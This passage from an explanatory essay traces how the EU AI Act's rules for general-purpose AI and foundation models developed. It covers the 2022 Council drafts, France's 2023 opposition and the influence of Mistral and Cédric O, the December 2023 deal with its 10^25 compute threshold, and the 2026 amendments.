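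The fourth Czech text, which the Council of the European Union circulated on 19 October, incorporated the point about sandboxes and codes. It also required the Commission to consider the specific features of the AI value chain, which resembles a phrase in Belgium's proposal. The September text had omitted breaches by makers of general-purpose AI from the list of infringements that carried fines, and the fourth text added them. Worsøe (2022), a Danish official, said in the presentation *Status of the negotiations of the AI Act* that the Council was "close to agreement" by 1 November. Worsøe expected the remaining work to concern mainly the list of high-risk uses.

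Ministers adopted the general approach on 6 December 2022. The vote was unanimous (Council of the EU, 2024), so France supported postponing duties that its own presidency had drafted.

| | French text, May 2022 | General approach, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the maker's main duties | With the Act itself | When the Commission's implementing acts apply |
| Requirements for the system | Selected high-risk requirements | The whole high-risk chapter, as the Commission adapts it |
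| Conformity assessment | By the maker | By the maker |
| Exclusion of high-risk uses | Allowed in good faith | Allowed in good faith |
| Action against misuse | On statistically significant trends | On any misuse, in proportion |
| Information for downstream providers | Required, subject to trade secrets | Required, subject to trade secrets; the Commission may add detail |
| Small and medium-sized firms | Exempt | Exempt, unless they have partner or linked enterprises |

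The Council kept both the principle that makers of general-purpose AI should have binding duties and most of the French structure. It decided that the maker should share responsibility for a high-risk use, but it postponed the content of the most important duties and so left open how large that share would be.

The postponement satisfied neither side. Creative Commons' *As European Council Adopts AI Act Position, Questions Remain on GPAI* (2022) warned that the delay left developers uncertain and could become a significant barrier to innovation and sharing. BusinessEurope still wanted an impact assessment, with full consultation, on how to divide responsibilities fairly.

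Bitkom, the German digital industry association, rejected both the inclusion of general-purpose AI and the use of implementing acts in its *Comment on the Council's General Approach* (2022), because it thought the legislature should decide so central a question itself. If the articles stayed, Bitkom wanted makers to be able to permit a particular high-risk use when the customer agreed in writing to take over the maker's duties. The maker would then only have to supply the necessary information. In such cases, the rules would have been close to Slovenia's position, with an added right to information. A large customer might have negotiated good terms, but a start-up would probably have had to accept whatever the maker offered.

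### Did lobbying cause the change?

The September redraft benefited industry by delaying the main duties and making technical feasibility a criterion. DigitalEurope had complained about the French text since at least June, and companies may well have lobbied governments in private, but no direct evidence shows that either led to the redraft. The presidency's cover note attributes the new text to written comments that governments had sent by 2 September. It does not identify who proposed implementing acts, but Germany's comments on these articles did not propose them.

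The public interventions also poorly match the timing of the redraft. The ten associations issued their statement four days after it but still addressed the French proposal. In its non-paper, the US urged the Czech presidency to reconsider Articles 4a and 4b in the second part of its text, as though that part had not yet appeared.

OpenAI's paper dates from the same month as the redraft, but the reports do not establish which came first. OpenAI said it had commented at the request of EU policymakers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU's AI Act*. PYMNTS writes that OpenAI successfully argued against including its general-purpose systems in the high-risk category, but that does not describe the Council's text very well. Neither the French draft nor the general approach classed these systems as high-risk in themselves, and both applied high-risk requirements to systems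 with a possible high-risk use.

Governments' influence is easier to trace. Germany had asked the presidency to remove a phrase from Article 4b that made voluntary technical standards sound compulsory, and the phrase does not appear in the October text.

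## Why France opposed binding rules for foundation models in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before ministers adopted the Council's general approach. The Parliament had not yet settled its position, so it had time to respond. In June 2023 it adopted duties for the makers of foundation models, a term new to the bill. By November the French government was among the main opponents of such duties, eighteen months after its own Council presidency had proposed binding rules for general-purpose AI.

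### Parliament's Article 28b

The European Parliament put its rules for foundation models into a new Article 28b, which applied whether the provider sold its model alone, built it into a product, ran it as an online service or published it as open source. Article 28b had neither of the limits in France's Article 4b, which had covered only systems with a possible high-risk use and had exempted smaller firms.

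Before release, the provider had to reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document those it could not remove. It had to examine its data sources for bias, test the model extensively, run a quality management system and register the model in the EU database. The Parliament mentioned independent experts as one way to assess a model, but did not require approval from an outside body. Makers of generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video, also had to build in safeguards against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on.

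None of this depended on an intended purpose, but the maker still had to decide which risks were foreseeable. Foreseeing risks to democracy is arguably harder than foreseeing risks in hiring, since Annex III at least lists the uses that count as high-risk.

The Parliament offered downstream providers more than France had. When a company built a foundation model directly into a high-risk system, the model's maker had to supply the documentation, technical access and other help the company needed to comply. Trade secrets could be shared only once confidentiality measures were in place, which suggests that a supplier could not refuse help just because it involved trade secrets. Article 28a also made unfair terms unenforceable if a supplier had imposed them on a start-up or a small or medium-sized firm. The start-up with the CV-screening tool could therefore have insisted on help, even from a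 small supplier.

### The tiered plan

In the autumn, the negotiators moved away from uniform rules. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) describes a trilogue on 24 October that seemed close to agreement on two tiers. Spain, which then chaired the Council, circulated a draft on 5 November. It would require providers of all foundation models to document their models' capabilities and limits and show that they complied with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also have to register them, assess systemic risks (risks to society as a whole) and accept audits.

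The Council wanted the Commission to define "most powerful" within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, while the Parliament wanted the criteria in the Act itself. The Council had similarly postponed the main duties in December 2022.

A few days later, at a meeting of the Council's working party, governments objected to any rules for foundation models. The Parliament's negotiators reportedly ended a meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. According to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, France and Germany led the resistance and argued that the plan would hurt domestic companies such as the French start-up Mistral AI.

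### The three governments' alternative

On 18 November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a non-paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. They argued that the Act should regulate the application of AI "and not the technology as such", because the risks lay in how people applied AI systems. They therefore wanted the law to cover general-purpose AI systems but not the underlying models. They did not specify what duties the makers of those systems should have.

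For foundation models, the governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", which could follow principles the G7 had agreed. Developers would have to publish a model card for each foundation model, a short document explaining how the model worked, what it could do and what its limits were. The governments suggested that the card could include, for example, the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the intended use, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

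An AI governance body could help to write guidelines and check the cards. Companies could report breaches to the body, which would publish suspected violations. There would be no sanctions at first, but the EU could create them after an impact assessment if developers repeatedly failed to correct reported breaches during an observation period. The governments mentioned sanctions only for breaches of transparency requirements. They had also promised that the codes would secure models against abuse, but described no penalty for a developer that neglected this.

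In their non-paper, France, Germany and Italy also opposed a two-tier approach. This is the hardest of its positions to explain as protection for small European firms, because Kohn and van Neerven expected the stricter tier to affect mainly non-European providers.

Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* called the non-paper a U-turn. The Parliament rejected it, but Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) predicted that the Council would have no qualified majority for statutory rules on models without these three governments. France could therefore obstruct a deal but could not impose its alternative on the Parliament.

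### Mistral AI and Cédric O

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, made much the same argument in public. In October 2023 he compared the company's models to a programming language, which people can use to write useful software or malware, and said application developers should make their products safe (Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023)). On 16 November, two days before the non-paper, Willison (2023) quoted Mensch's objection to the Act: "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage." Unlike a programming language, however, a language model trained on biased data can make a recruiter's tool favour some applicants over others.

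Cédric O was France's minister for digital affairs until May 2022, the month the French presidency circulated its text. In April 2023 he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral through his consulting firm, and he advised the company on public affairs until February 2024, according to the record of a parliamentary inquiry, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026). PYMNTS reported that Senator Catherine Morin-Desailly had accused O and Mistral of trying to weaken the Act.

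O told the inquiry under oath in May 2026 that his positions had not changed at all. He said the rules he had publicly opposed entered the bill in September 2023. The Parliament had adopted Article 28b in June, but O mainly objected to rules based on computing power, which were part of the later tiered plan. He said he would accept very strong duties for AI in risky fields, or for companies with enough users to shape the market. The French text of 2022 was also questionable by that standard, because it placed duties on makers before anyone had used their systems in a risky field. O did not say whether he had agreed with that text.

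The timing and the similarity of the arguments make it plausible that Mistral influenced the government, but they do not show how much. Mistral was a European alternative to the American giants, but MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reports that it was negotiating a partnership with one of them, Microsoft, while it lobbied for looser rules. The deal, announced in February 2024, gave Mistral access to Microsoft's computing resources, according to TIME's *Mistral AI*.

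### Was it a reversal?

| | French presidency's text, May 2022 | Non-paper, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What is regulated | General-purpose systems, including pre-trained models supplied on their own | General-purpose systems by law; foundation models through codes of conduct |
| What triggers duties | A possible high-risk use | For the model card, developing a foundation model; for systems, not specified |
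| Whether they bind | Yes, with fines | The model card is mandatory, but without sanctions at first |
| Who checks | The maker, subject to questions from national authorities | An AI governance body could check the model cards |
| Who is exempt | Small and medium-sized firms; makers that exclude high-risk uses in good faith | No exemption from the model card |

In 2022 the French presidency proposed legal requirements with fines, but in 2023 France wanted a voluntary arrangement with one compulsory document, a model card. The 2023 non-paper was stricter on exemptions, because even the smallest developer would have had to publish a model card.

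The distinction between AI systems and the models inside them explains part of France's disagreement with the Parliament, but not why France wanted so much less from some model suppliers in 2023 than in 2022. According to a Spanish presidency note of 28 November, from the Council of the European Union, the Council's Article 4b regulated general-purpose systems, while the Parliament's Article 28b regulated models before anyone had put them into a system. One defence of France's consistency is that the non-paper still favoured regulating systems. But the 2022 French draft had also covered companies that supplied only a pre-trained model. Under that draft, a large firm licensing such a model to recruiters would have had to assess its conformity and affix a CE mark. Under the non-paper, the same firm would have had to publish a model card.

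Another possibility is that the 2022 text was never French policy, since the presidency was drafting for other governments too. However, France voted for the general approach in December 2022, when it no longer held the presidency. The content of the duties was still open, so France could have supported the text without wanting heavy duties, but it is unlikely to have done so if it rejected binding ones altogether.

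A change of ministers explains less of France's opposition. O had left the government, but he opposed the new rules too, and Emmanuel Macron was president in both years. A French reshuffle also cannot explain why Germany joined the opposition after asking in 2022 for clearer limits on what makers could decide for themselves. Germany had a company in a similar position, Aleph Alpha, which had recently received a funding commitment of $500 million, according to Kohn and van Neerven.

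The remaining explanation is the emergence of domestic model makers, but the French text would probably have exempted Mistral. Mensch told the same inquiry that the company started on 28 April 2023 with about fifteen people besides its founders (Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026)). By that December it was probably still within the limits on staff and turnover. The large sums it had raised would not have mattered, because low sales were enough.

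The rule on linked firms would have affected Mistral only if it had certain kinds of shareholder. Under the EU's definition of smaller firms, another company normally becomes a partner enterprise when it holds at least 25 per cent of the capital or votes, and a linked enterprise when it controls the firm. Venture capital funds can exceed 25 per cent without becoming partners, as long as they do not take control. Mistral would therefore have kept its exemption, even under the stricter wording of December 2022, if its large investors were all venture capital funds that did not control it. It would have lost the exemption if an industrial company had held a 30 per cent stake.

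France therefore did not have to abandon its 2022 text to protect Mistral as it was in 2023. It could have defended Article 4b, with its exemption, against Article 28b, which had none. Protecting a national champion makes more sense as a motive if the government expected Mistral to grow. Mistral would have lost the exemption once it succeeded, and since it meant to compete with OpenAI, it would have hoped to build models in the upper tier. By May 2026 it had 1,000 employees. On this reading, the new companies gave France a reason to oppose the rules, and France could use the distinction between systems and models to argue against them in a way that fitted the Council's earlier position.

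### The December 2023 deal

On 19 November the Commission proposed a compromise that kept the tiers but softened the duties, and replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model". The Spanish presidency developed this approach in a note of 28 November. Under the note, a model was presumed to belong in the upper tier if its training had taken more than 10^26 floating-point operations (basic calculations) or if it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Companies could use codes of practice to show that they complied, and a footnote provided for model cards. These were concessions to the three governments, but the duties would still be binding.

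The note also kept much of the 2022 scheme. If customers could use a general-purpose system directly for a high-risk purpose, its provider would have to list such uses in the instructions and meet requirements that the Commission would adapt in implementing acts.

The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, a trilogue draft of 6 December, lowered the computing threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 and dropped the test based on business users. It required model evaluation only for the upper tier, whereas the November text had required it for all models. It exempted open-source models outside that tier from most duties, but not those on copyright and training data. The exemption suited Mistral, which had released its first models openly.

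The negotiators reached a deal that month, and the final Act follows this draft closely. It requires providers of general-purpose AI models to:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- give downstream providers the information they need to understand the model and comply with the Act, subject to protection for trade secrets;
- adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

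The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Its provider must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, carry out adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion. Cédric O told the inquiry that companies above the threshold had to ask for authorisation, but the trilogue draft required them only to notify the Commission within two weeks and allowed them to argue that their model was an exception.

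For an ordinary language model, these duties are lighter than those France proposed in 2022. Its maker does not have to test for possible use in hiring, carry out a conformity assessment or affix a CE mark. For the most powerful models, the Act goes further in some respects, notably by requiring incident reports, which France had left to downstream providers. A critique in Verfassungsblog (2023) called the minimum standards "extremely weak" and estimated that only GPT-4 and perhaps a few other models then exceeded the threshold. It also cited Mistral as evidence that smaller models were becoming more capable, which makes computing power a less reliable measure of risk.

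After failing to prevent binding rules, a second tier and sanctions, France kept pressing for changes before the ambassadors' vote on 2 February 2024. Mangin reported in *EU Member States voice their concerns and questions before voting* that Paris and Berlin were said to want to reopen the question of general-purpose AI systems. France was also concerned about how much companies would have to reveal about payments for copyrighted training data. The ambassadors nevertheless approved the agreement.

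### From opposition to revising the threshold

Before the ministers' final vote in May 2024, France welcomed the Act as a first building block of AI regulation worldwide. In its statement, published in the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), it also asked for flexible updating, "in particular for the classification parameters applicable to general-purpose AI models". By then France accepted that extra rules would apply to the most powerful models, and was concentrating on which models those rules would cover.

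France made the request more urgently in a document dated 20 January 2025, which Bertuzzi and Comte obtained and describe in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (2025). France wanted the Commission to revise the threshold and the other criteria by 2 August 2025, when the duties for model providers would start. A higher threshold would spare more models the stricter rules, although their article does not give the figure France wanted. France also asked for the Digital Markets Act, which restrains dominant technology companies, to cover the whole AI value chain. It was apparently willing to accept more regulation that would mainly affect large foreign competitors.

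The government was divided on copyright. Bertuzzi and Comte describe the culture ministry as close to rights holders and the economy ministry as trying to promote start-ups such as Mistral.

Mensch's criticism had meanwhile softened. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that in March 2025 Mensch considered the Act premature but "in a workable state". A year later he told the parliamentary inquiry that Mistral could afford its five compliance staff, but that such costs would frighten someone starting a company and so favoured large firms.

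France's position on the 2026 amendments is less clear. In January 2025 it asked for a legislative pause so that the EU could concentrate on applying the existing rules, which is hard to reconcile with reopening the Act a year later. But the amendments also delayed the rules for high-risk systems, which fits France's long-standing wish to reduce burdens on companies. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) justifies the changes partly by the late preparation of technical standards. O, who by then ran a company selling educational AI to parents, told the inquiry that he regretted the delay, especially where children were concerned.

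The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 as planned, and the Commission has been able to fine their providers since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The main requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring will not apply until December 2027, so the maker of a language model already has binding duties under the Act, while a start-up that turns the model into a CV-screening tool does not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements.

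The amendments also address responsibility for other people's uses in one area, by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. A provider can break the ban without intending such material if it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate safety measures. Users are liable only if they use the system to generate such material.
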